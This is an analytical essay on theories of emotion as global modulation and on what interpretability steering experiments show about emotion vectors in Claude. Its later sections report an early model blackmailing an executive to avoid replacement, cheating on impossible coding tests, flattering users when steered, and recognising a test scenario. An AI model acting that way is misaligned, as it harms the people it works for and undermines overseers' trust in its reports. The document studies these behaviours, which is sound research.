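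| Emotion | What happens to the current plan | What the system does next |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | It achieves its subgoals | Continues, with changes where necessary |
| Sadness | It fails, or the goal is lost | Does nothing, or searches for a new plan |
| Anxiety | Something threatens self-preservation | Stops, watches for danger or escapes |
| Anger | Something frustrates it | Tries harder or attacks |
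| Disgust | Something violates a goal related to taste | Rejects the substance or withdraws |

A mode makes a small set of goals and skills available and leaves some room for choice among them. A frightened mammal, for example, may freeze, flee or fight, whereas an insect that detects a particular cue performs a fixed action.

The intensity of an emotion corresponds to how much of the system is in that emotion's mode. If 20 out of 100 equally important processors are in the anger mode, the anger is mild, and if 90 are, it is strong. Reach is therefore a matter of degree, measured by how many processors respond to the signal, not how many send it.

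Oatley and Johnson-Laird note that the facial and physiological changes of an emotion usually last a few seconds or at most a few minutes, while moods can last several hours, long after the event that caused them. They guess that quick signals travel along non-specific nerve pathways and sustained ones through peptides or other chemicals. They do not say where in the brain the signals start.

The mode can also begin before the person recognizes it. Someone may talk loudly and lean forward, but feel angry only after a friend asks why they are angry. In adults, a full emotion usually includes a conscious evaluation of what has happened, but the mode does not require one.

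### Shared settings

Psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory describes emotions as settings of a few parameters that influence all of a mind's processing. Joschka Bach developed it into a computer architecture called MicroPsi, which he describes in *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence* (2009). The parameters include arousal, which determines how ready the system is to act, the resolution level, which determines how finely it perceives and plans, and the selection threshold, which determines how easily it switches from one motive to another.

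Suppose the current motive has strength $s_c$ and a rival has strength $s_r$. In simplified form, the rival takes over only if

$$s_r > s_c + \theta$$

where $\theta$ is the selection threshold. If a hungry animal is looking for food with a motive strength of 5 and its thirst reaches 6, it will turn to looking for water when $\theta$ is 0.5, but not when $\theta$ is 2. A low threshold makes the animal responsive and easy to distract, and may cause it to switch back and forth between food and water. A high threshold makes it persistent, or stubborn.

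In Bach's theory, anger is a combination of high arousal, coarse resolution and strong resistance to switching motives, and it does not require a separate module. An angry system acts quickly, overlooks details and sticks to its goal. Sadness combines low arousal with fine resolution. These settings change with the urgency of the system's needs, including its need for certainty and for a sense of competence. An emotion lasts as long as the settings stay in place.

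Simon's theory describes a change in what the system is doing, while this one describes a change in how the system does it. When an animal's settings change, it looks for food differently, even if its goal stays the same. A computer program could store each setting as a single number that every process reads, so the setting would affect the whole program despite being stored in one place.

### Coordination, with or without a coordinator

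Leda Cosmides and John Tooby propose that emotions are superordinate programs, which switch the mind's other programs on or off and adjust them to suit a situation that our ancestors met repeatedly. In their evolutionary account, a mind with many specialized programs needs this coordination for two reasons. Programs can conflict, as when someone is ready to fall asleep but a predator is nearby. A situation can also call for several changes at once. Escaping, for example, may require both a faster heartbeat and sharper hearing.

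In *Human Emotions*, Al-Shawaf, Conroy-Beam and colleagues say that such a program coordinates many processes, including attention, perception, memory, categorization, learning, the allocation of energy, physiology and behaviour. This requires a much broader reach than Simon's account does, because the emotion directly adjusts all these processes instead of only replacing a goal. "Superordinate" describes the program's control over other programs, not its size or location, so a few cells or a large network could implement it.

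In the psychologist Klaus Scherer's component process model, an emotion is an episode in which bodily responses, motivation, expression, feeling and appraisal change in synchrony. The model does not attribute this coordination to a superordinate program. An emotion begins when someone evaluates an event as important to their concerns, and it ends as the components become less synchronized. *Emotions are emergent processes* (Scherer, 2009) argues that a computer model of emotion therefore needs a dynamic architecture.

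This theory comes closest to requiring something distributed, because no single component can be in synchrony by itself. But its definition allows synchrony to arise in different ways, just as five machines can run in time because they all follow one clock or because each adjusts to the others.

The theories compare as follows:

| Emotion as | What it changes | Trigger | How long it lasts | Where the mechanism sits |
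|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt | Which goals are in control | Urgent events, needs or memories | The interrupt is brief, but the new program can continue | Unspecified |
| State produced by an alarm or a disposition | Many components | Signs of an urgent need, or reminders | From very brief to long-term | The alarm is a distinct central mechanism |
| Mode | Which processors are active and which goals have priority | A change in a plan's prospects | Seconds to hours | Source unspecified, signals reach the whole system |
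| Parameter settings | How the system perceives, plans and switches motives | Urgency of needs | As long as the settings last | No separate emotion module |
| Superordinate program | Attention, memory, physiology and more | A recurring type of situation | No fixed length | Unspecified |
| Synchronized components | Coordination between body and mind | Appraisal of an event as important | A brief episode | No single component |

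### Four requirements

These theories are mainly proposals about how a mind could work. Their proponents support them with everyday examples and some general findings, but no decisive experiments. The theories therefore cannot prove that emotion is global modulation, but they can help make the idea precise enough to test. Together, they suggest four requirements.

The state must have *wide reach*, affecting many processes and not just one output. All six theories include this requirement in some form, though in Simon's the effects spread indirectly, through the choice of goals.

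An emotional state must change how the system processes other information, not just add a piece of information. For example, someone who reads about a burglary has a new thought, but if the news also frightens them, they may get up to check the door when they hear a creak in the hall that they would ignore on any other night.

The difference between adding information and changing the processing can be hard to pin down. Suppose a noise of loudness $x$ produces a reaction $r$, and fear changes a variable $m$ from 1 to 3. Fear might add to the reaction or multiply it:

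$$r = x + m \qquad\text{or}\qquad r = m\,x$$

Suppose a quiet noise has loudness $x = 1$, a loud one has $x = 5$, and the emotional state has a value of 1 when calm and 3 in fear. Adding the state's value to $x$ gives reactions of 2 and 6 when calm and 4 and 8 in fear, so the gap between the two reactions is 4 in both states. Multiplying gives 1 and 5 when calm and 3 and 15 in fear, so the gap grows from 4 to 12. Fear therefore makes the reaction more sensitive to loudness only when it multiplies.

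But addition can have a similar result if a later step has a threshold. Suppose the person gets up only when $r$ is above 7. The loud noise then gets them up when they are afraid (8) but not when they are calm (6), and the quiet noise never does. Fear has changed what the loud noise leads to, although it only added 2 at the first step. To tell whether a state modulates a process, one therefore has to vary both the state and the process's ordinary input and look at the final result.

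Priority over current activity means that the state can displace what the system was doing. This fits fear well but happiness badly, since Oatley and Johnson-Laird describe happiness as the mode in which the current plan continues. A high selection threshold also protects the current motive from interruption. A more accurate requirement is that emotion makes it easier or harder for one goal to displace another. This covers both the frightened television viewer and an experienced programmer who enjoys fixing one bug after another.

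*Persistence* requires that the effects be able to outlast the event that caused them, as when the viewer stays wary after the noise has stopped. Simon's theory supports this requirement least, because only the new program persists. Sloman's account of grief complicates it, because grief can be inactive for long periods and then return. A test should therefore check for effects that remain or return later, without requiring an internal signal that stays high throughout.

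A system could satisfy one or two of the requirements for emotions in this sense and fail the rest. For example, a thermostat setting persists and changes how a heating system responds to temperature, but it affects little else. A pager can interrupt a doctor without changing how the doctor thinks.

### Whether the mechanism itself has to be spread out

None of the four requirements sets a minimum number of components for producing the signal. Wide reach requires many processes to receive the signal, but one component can supply them all if it has enough connections or writes to a place they all read.

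These theories allow global effects to have a localized cause. Sloman's alarm is a distinct mechanism with effects throughout the system. In Oatley and Johnson-Laird's theory, signals are global because they reach the whole system, whatever their source. MicroPsi can implement global modulation with numbers that several processes share. Scherer's theory requires an emotional state to involve several components, but it does not rule out a small common cause. An experiment that located that cause would not have located the whole emotion.

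A better argument for a distributed mechanism concerns the alarm's inputs. An alarm has to detect danger in sights, sounds, bodily states and memories, and one small component is unlikely to analyse all of them by itself. This only shows that the alarm needs many inputs, though, because other components can do the analysis and send the alarm their results. Redundancy is another reason to expect several sources, because an animal with only one fear mechanism could lose all its fear to a small injury. But the theories do not make this practical advantage part of the definition of emotion.

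A small part of the brain can modulate a great many processes. The locus coeruleus, a cluster of nerve cells in the brainstem, has some tens of thousands of neurons in humans, out of roughly 86 billion in the whole brain, but their fibres branch so widely that they reach most of the cortex. They release noradrenaline, which affects alertness and attention and can change how strongly other neurons respond to their inputs. This change in response strength resembles the multiplying version of fear in the example above. However, the locus coeruleus is not an emotion centre, since it is also active during ordinary wakefulness and demanding tasks.

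### The dispute over emotion in the brain

Reichman and colleagues invoke the constructionist view that general-purpose processes produce emotions. Neuroscientists have long debated this view against localist theories, in which each basic emotion has its own brain regions.

Two reviews of brain-imaging studies reached opposite conclusions about whether each emotion has its own pattern of brain activity. *Neuroimaging Support for Discrete Neural Correlates of Basic Emotions* (Vytal and Hamann, 2010) found that fear, anger, disgust, sadness and happiness each had a consistent pattern of regional activity, and that any two of these patterns differed. *The Brain Basis of Emotion* (Lindquist et al., 2012) found little evidence that any emotion consistently and specifically corresponds to a distinct region. The same regions were active across several emotions and in non-emotional tasks.

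Some of the evidence on the two sides is compatible. Suppose fear activates regions A and B, anger activates B and C, and sadness activates A and C. Any two of these emotions can be told apart, as Vytal and Hamann found, yet no region is specific to one emotion, as Lindquist and colleagues would predict. The reviews differ partly in whether they test for distinguishable patterns or for regions dedicated to one emotion.

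Localists and constructionists disagree mainly about which tissue produces an emotion and whether that tissue has other functions. Their dispute has little bearing on how many processes an emotion affects. A localist can hold that a dedicated fear circuit changes attention, memory and heart rate all at once, and a constructionist can attribute the same effects to general-purpose networks. A widely distributed network could also produce only a frightened facial expression.

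The architectural theories of Oatley and Johnson-Laird and of Sloman both describe emotional states that can affect a whole system, but they disagree about whether there are basic emotions. Oatley and Johnson-Laird accept a small set of them, as localists generally do. Sloman thinks the notion is misleading, because fear in insects, rabbits and humans may have no mechanism in common.

The neuron count by Reichman and colleagues also does little to support constructionism in language models. Constructionism requires the components to be general-purpose. Reichman and colleagues describe the neurons as "multi-purpose", but they did not test whether the same neurons also respond selectively to subjects such as cooking or sport, or whether the model uses them in tasks unrelated to emotion. If a model had a very large number of neurons that only processed emotion, its emotion processing would be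 distributed, but not in the constructionist sense. Repeating the count with non-emotional categories would show how many of the neurons respond selectively to other subjects, and ablating them during arithmetic or factual recall would show whether the model needs them for those tasks.

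## Whether either picture meets the requirement of global modulation

The theories set no minimum number of neurons or heads for an emotion signal, so whether either picture meets the requirement depends on what the signal does once it is in the residual stream. The best evidence comes from experiments in which Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded its choices and behavior as well as its tone. These experiments mainly concern reach. The evidence on persistence is mixed, and there is very little on priority or on changes in how the model processes other information.

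### Two routes from the stream to the reply

Suppose a few neurons in some layer add $\alpha v_e$ to the stream. Part of this addition can survive to the last layer, where the output matrix $W_U$ turns the stream into scores for the next token. Leaving normalization aside, the scores change by

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \alpha\, W_U v_e$$

Adding the anger vector to the residual stream directly raises the scores of words such as "rage" and "fury". It can also change what later heads and neurons write to the stream, and only this indirect route can have a wide effect. A neuron in the last layer has no later layers to influence, so it can do little more than affect word choice.

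One could separate the two routes by running the later layers on the unsteered residual stream and adding the vector only at the end. If the reply changed as much as it does under ordinary steering, the emotion would affect only word choice. The studies of emotion neurons and heads mostly don't show which route the emotion takes, because each measured a single outcome, such as a label or the tone of a short reply.

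### Preferences between activities

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between 64 activities, presented in all 4,032 ordered pairs. They used its choices to compute Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Without any steering, activities with a higher projection on the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and activities with a higher projection on the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

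The researchers then steered half of the activities, adding an emotion vector at the words that described them, in the middle layers. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the chance of winning a comparison against an activity whose score is $\Delta$ points lower is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

so an activity that was level with its rival would win 77% of the time after the first change and 15% after the second. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely matched how each vector correlated with preference beforehand (r = 0.85).

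These results show that later components read the emotion vectors. Steering acted on the words for the activity, but the model gave its answer at a later token. The vector therefore could not affect the answer directly, and attention heads must have carried some effect of it to that token. Steering also had a strong effect only in the middle layers, although the projections correlated with preference about equally well at all depths.

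The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the steering was so strong. Natural "blissful" projections on the 64 activities ran from −0.019 to 0.038, apparently measured as cosine similarities. Steering at strength 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the residual stream vector, which would raise a cosine of zero to $0.5/\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 0.45, more than ten times the highest natural value. At strength 0.3, Claude described defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity", and at 0.5 its description no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from the model losing track of what the activity was.

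The design also limits what the experiment can show about modulation. Each vector was applied to the description of only one option, which is closer to changing that option's appeal than to changing the model's mood. To test for mood, researchers would need to steer the whole conversation, without singling out any option, and check whether the model's preferences shifted, for instance toward safer activities under fear.

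### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The experiments on behavior come closer to such a test, since the steering continued throughout the task. In the blackmail scenario, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The cheating experiment used seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass. One task, for example, requires summing 100,000 numbers in a tenth of a millisecond. The table shows how often the model blackmailed the executive or cheated on the tests.

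| Test | Strength | Unsteered | More desperate | Less desperate | More calm | Less calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, one scenario | 0.05 | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheating, summing task | 0.05 | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Cheating, all seven tasks | 0.1 | – | about 70% | about 5% | about 10% | about 65% |

This steering was much closer to the natural range. At strength 0.05, it shifts a cosine by about 0.05. When Sofroniew and colleagues measured all 171 vectors just before Claude's replies to a mixed set of prompts, the averages ranged from −0.044 for "impatient" to 0.050 for "empathetic". Steering an entire task at a constant strength is still artificial, but these results are better evidence about normal operation than the Elo changes are.

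The blackmail experiment used an early snapshot of the model because the final version too often recognizes the scenario as a test. Sofroniew and colleagues say the released model rarely blackmails anyone.

The effects differ between emotions in ways that a simple scale from bad to good could not produce. Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" lowered the blackmail rate. Steering away from "nervous" raised it, and the model then reasoned confidently with few moral reservations. When the model was steered toward "angry", blackmail peaked at a strength of only 0.025 and then declined, because at high strengths the model told the whole company about the affair and so gave up its leverage.

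The vectors also affected sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Steering toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased it. For example, when steered toward "loving" at strength 0.1, the model told a user who believed their paintings predicted disasters that this was "a profound gift". Steering away from these emotions reduced sycophancy but made the replies harsher. Steering toward "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also increased harshness, with mixed effects on sycophancy. The "calm" vector therefore doesn't simply improve behaviour, since it made the model less likely to blackmail or cheat but more sycophantic.

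The vectors do more than add emotional words. In one transcript of the summing task, steering toward "desperate" led the model to cheat while its reasoning stayed composed and methodical. Steering away from "calm" also led to cheating, but with capital letters and outbursts. A change in word choice alone would not explain the first case well.

These results are good evidence that emotion vectors can affect several kinds of decision. But the decisions may all depend on the same earlier judgement, such as how urgent the situation is, and steering may change only that judgement. This would be enough for Simon's theory but not for Cosmides and Tooby's.

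### A feeling that follows the passage

Claude's emotion vectors follow the current passage. When Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions, and they may return to tracking those of the Assistant (the role the model plays in conversations) when the story ends. Sofroniew and colleagues also tested 16 texts in which two people feel different emotions. When a later sentence referred to one of them again, the vector for that person's emotion rose in the late layers and the vector for the other person's stayed low.

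They then searched for a signal that reflects a speaker's emotional state at every token, even where that state is irrelevant. They generated dialogues with a preamble that assigned the speaker one of 15 emotions, then trained a probe to identify the emotion from activations during the speaker's turns. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| What the speaker does after the preamble | Probe accuracy |
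|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind another emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story about another emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

The probe seems to succeed, but Sofroniew and colleagues inferred from its messy results on natural text that it had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues.

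The neutral-topic condition is the most informative because it placed an emotional preamble before existing everyday conversations, which could contain no hints of the assigned emotion. In the other conditions, a model that had been given the emotion wrote the speaker's words and may have left hints of it. Accuracy was much lower without such hints but still nearly six times chance, so some information about the earlier emotion seems to reach later, unrelated words. This information could be a trace of a lasting state, or attention heads may just retrieve it from the preamble.

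### Does recall count as persistence?

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that attention heads look up earlier emotions when they are needed, and that our intuitions about persistence may not suit transformers. There is a good case for counting such recall as persistence. The information that heads read from earlier tokens stays available as long as those tokens remain in the model's context. A transformer can therefore read its past directly, while a brain has to maintain a state through continuing activity or chemistry. Sloman's account of grief also allows an emotion to lie dormant until something brings it back. If an event keeps changing what the model does, it should not matter much whether a signal stayed high in between.

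The trouble is that recalling an emotion differs from being in an emotional state. Someone can remember yesterday's fright accurately and be perfectly relaxed. Suppose the stream had a fear score of 5 when the user mentioned an eviction notice, and a head copies this score in proportion to its attention:

$$\text{recalled fear} = A_{ij} \times 5$$

If the user later asks about moving house, the head may give the notice 20% of its attention and retrieve a fear score of 1. If the user asks to convert miles into kilometres, the head may give the notice only 0.2% of its attention and retrieve a score of 0.01. The fear would affect relevant tasks but barely affect unrelated ones, whereas we expect a mood, such as the television viewer's continuing wariness, to affect both.

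Recalling an earlier emotion should count towards global modulation only if it also happens where that emotion is irrelevant, not just when the information is requested. The neutral-topic result suggests that some recall of this kind occurs, but it doesn't show that this influences the model's behaviour.

A cleaner test would have the model read the same neutral passage twice, once with fear steering and once without, and then answer unrelated questions with the steering off. Because the words are identical, any difference in the answers must come from information stored during the reading. If the steered model wrote the passage itself, it might write frantically and then continue in that style just to stay consistent with its own text. Sofroniew and colleagues do not report a test like this. They found that the "desperate" score rose as attempts at the summing task failed and fell after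 the cheat worked, but each new failure could have raised the score on its own.

Training Claude to act as an assistant also raised its scores for emotions such as "brooding" and "reflective" and lowered its scores for "playful" and "enthusiastic". The changes were similar for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts (r = 0.90). This stable disposition is closer to temperament than to an emotion, since no event in the conversation causes it.

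### Attention, thresholds and interruption

An emotion vector in the stream could change how the model handles other information. Attention is the clearest case. Leaving out normalization, scaling and token order, a head's score for how much position $i$ should attend to position $j$ is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, where the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine what the head looks for. Adding the fear vector at position $i$ changes the score to

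$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j + \alpha\, v_e^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$$

The second term can be large for some earlier tokens and small for others. If a head's matrices pair fear with threats, the head will attend more to the sentence about the broken lock and less to the one about the curtains when the fear direction is active. That would be modulation in the full sense, but it requires the head to have learned this pairing.

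Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that some heads in the middle layers may attend more to an option if it activates vectors for pleasant emotions, but they did not measure whether steering changes attention patterns. Comparing the heads' attention with and without steering would test this suggestion directly.

Effects on thresholds are also untested. An experiment could vary the number of failed attempts at each steering strength to see whether desperation makes the model more sensitive to pressure. The conduct experiments varied steering strength but not the severity of the situation in a controlled way, and the experiment with Tylenol prompts varied the danger but measured only projection scores.

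Percentages would also be misleading in such a test, because a larger increase under greater pressure does not by itself show greater sensitivity. Steering toward "desperate" raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, which multiplies the odds by about nine. The same multiplication would raise a rate of 2% in a milder scenario to only 16%. The steering could have added the same amount to an underlying score in both scenarios, even though the increase would be 50 points in one and 14 in the other.

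Something similar to interruption happens in the blackmail scenario. The model is assigned to go through an inbox, but when steered strongly enough toward desperation, it more often pursues its own survival instead. However, the steering was on from the start, so it didn't interrupt a task that was already running smoothly. In the cheating tasks, the steered model does almost the opposite. It keeps pursuing the same goal by worse means, which would resemble anger in Oatley and Johnson-Laird's scheme.

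The anger results come somewhat closer to showing a change in processing. Sofroniew and colleagues infer from the transcripts that extreme anger disrupted planning, because the model gave up leverage that a calmer schemer would have used. However, strong steering can degrade a model's performance in general, so steering equally strongly with a vector unrelated to emotion might also disrupt planning.

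A proper test of priority would give the model an ordinary task, such as proofreading a long document, and deliver an urgent message halfway through. A model steered toward fear should turn to the message sooner than an unsteered one, while a model steered toward happiness might finish the page first.

### Is wide reach special?

The most serious objection to treating these experiments as evidence of emotion is that any strong concept direction can influence much of the model's processing. All later layers read from the same residual stream, so they can use a direction for France or the colour red as well as one for fear. If broad influence were enough to make a direction an emotion, a transformer would have thousands of emotions, most of them representing unrelated concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues say that they do not mean to give emotion concepts unique status compared with other concepts,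 including hunger and physical soreness.

A related objection is that the vectors may not show that a model represents emotions at all. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story procedure using only averaged static word vectors, with no language model processing the text. These averages identified the emotion in stories on new topics, even though the writer was not allowed to name it. The vectors for the emotion words alone achieved most of this accuracy, although directions from the stories were reliably better. This greatly weakens the evidence from decoding, but not the evidence from steering, because the study did not test whether changing a direction changes a model's behavior.

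There is direct evidence that ordinary concepts have wide reach in Claude. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, examined representations that the model can put into words. They took the idea from global workspace theory, in which a piece of information becomes available to many of the brain's specialized processes by entering a shared space. Their method measures how a small change in the stream at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer at the same or later tokens, averaged over many texts:

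$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream and $t$ and $t'$ are token positions. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction that makes the model more likely, on average, to say a particular word now or later. The J-space consists of combinations of a few of these directions.

Gurnee and colleagues tested broadcast by replacing one concept with another and checking the effect on several tasks that use the concept. When they replaced France with China, Claude answered questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 tasks, the replacements produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Success varied a lot between the categories of concept, which were countries, months, animals and number words.

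The test didn't include emotions, though Gurnee and colleagues report that emotional reactions such as panic appear in the J-space during safety evaluations, even when the reply doesn't express them. One example comes close to testing an emotion. Claude read that its last choice had made it happy or sad, then had to repeat the choice or switch. The researchers changed the decision by swapping the directions for "repeat" and "switch". They did not swap the directions for happiness and sadness, so the result shows how a plan affects the answer rather than how an emotion does.

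The same paper suggests a limit on this reach. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced Spanish with French while Claude worked on a Spanish passage, Claude named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in it. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence. Anthropic also reports that Claude could converse normally without its J-space but lost more complex abilities. If emotions reach other processes only through the J-space, they may affect deliberate decisions but not much of the automatic processing. Their influence would then be narrower than in theories where an emotion also adjusts perception and attention.

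It therefore matters how much of an emotion vector lies in the J-space. For ordinary concepts, only 6% to 7% of a vector's variance lay there, but that part had most of the influence on what the model reported. When the researchers asked Claude to think of an item and swapped only the J-space part of the vector, the new item reached the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. One could split the "desperate" vector in the same way and steer the model with each part in the blackmail and cheating tasks. The result might differ for emotions, because an emotion could influence behaviour through parts of the residual stream that the model cannot easily put into words.

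### Coordinated change and its missing control

A defender of functional emotions can grant that affecting many outputs is too weak a requirement, and add that the effects must be coordinated. Replacing France with China changes many answers about a country, but it doesn't make the model more impatient or more willing to take risks. An emotion should change several processes in ways that fit together as a response to one kind of situation. Desperation, for instance, should make the model cut corners, accept more risk and look for a way out, even in tasks with different content.

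The conduct experiments provide some support for this reply, since one vector increased both blackmail and cheating, and "calm" reduced both. However, the model may have learned from stories that desperate characters do such things, and steering might make it write a desperate character. Sofroniew and colleagues accept something like this account but argue that the emotions are no less functional, because the Assistant is also a character that the model writes. For the theories of modulation, it matters whether steering changes how the model processes information or only which character it imitates.

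Without matched non-emotional directions, it is also unclear whether desperation has this effect because it is an emotion. A control would use the same kind of stories about characters who are in a hurry, hungry, ambitious or left-handed. Researchers would extract the vectors by the same procedure, steer in the same layers, and adjust the strengths until all the vectors disturbed unrelated text about equally. They would then measure risk-taking, persistence, attention to threats, cheating and tone. People who had not seen the results should predict how each emotion would change these outcomes.

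If left-handedness had no consistent effect and desperation matched the predictions, that would answer most of the triviality objection. If being in a hurry had the same effects as desperation, the important variable might be urgency, and calling it an emotion would add little. The effect could still count as global modulation, but then the requirement would not distinguish emotions from other states. Dörner's Psi theory, which describes emotions as general settings, could accept this more easily than most theories of emotion.

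Sofroniew and colleagues do not report steering with such controls. The nearest comparison uses their "deflection vectors", which come from dialogues in which a speaker hides an emotion. These vectors raise the scores of words for the hidden emotion, yet they changed blackmail rates little or not at all. So a direction's association with emotional vocabulary is not enough to change those rates substantially. But these vectors still concern emotion, and vectors for a deadline or a ruthless character might have more effect.

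### Which picture could pass

A small group of components that write emotion signals could meet the reach requirement if they lie early enough and many later processes read their output. In this strongest version of the localized picture, an emotion would be arranged somewhat like the locus coeruleus, with few sources and many targets. The heads that several emotions seem to share in Llama might carry general signals such as arousal. But existing experiments tested only whether small sets of components affect recognition or tone. Enhancing these components while the model chooses between activities or attempts an impossible programming task would test whether they also affect other behavior.

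Components distributed across the model could also have wide reach in the same way. The steering results on Claude support wide reach for emotion directions in the residual stream, but they are compatible with either localized or distributed components, because steering bypasses whatever normally writes the vector.

Neither picture meets the requirement of global modulation if the signal affects only the choice of words or an emotion label. Most ablation studies cannot yet rule this out for the components they found.

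Even where an emotion representation has wide reach, it is uncertain whether it persists, and whether it takes priority or changes processing is mostly untested. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly describes the current evidence as concerning "emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions". That seems right, although the conduct experiments show that these concepts do more than help a model recognize emotions in text.

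Whether an emotion's effects are coordinated could depend on how many components write it. Suppose one set of neurons writes the desperation that makes the model cheat, and another writes the desperation that makes it harsh. A vector averaged over many stories would combine the two, so steering with it would produce both effects together even if they often occurred separately in normal use. Ablating different groups of components could test this. If cheating and harshness always decline together, a common signal probably coordinates them. If one can disappear without the other, the single emotion vector may be partly a product of averaging.
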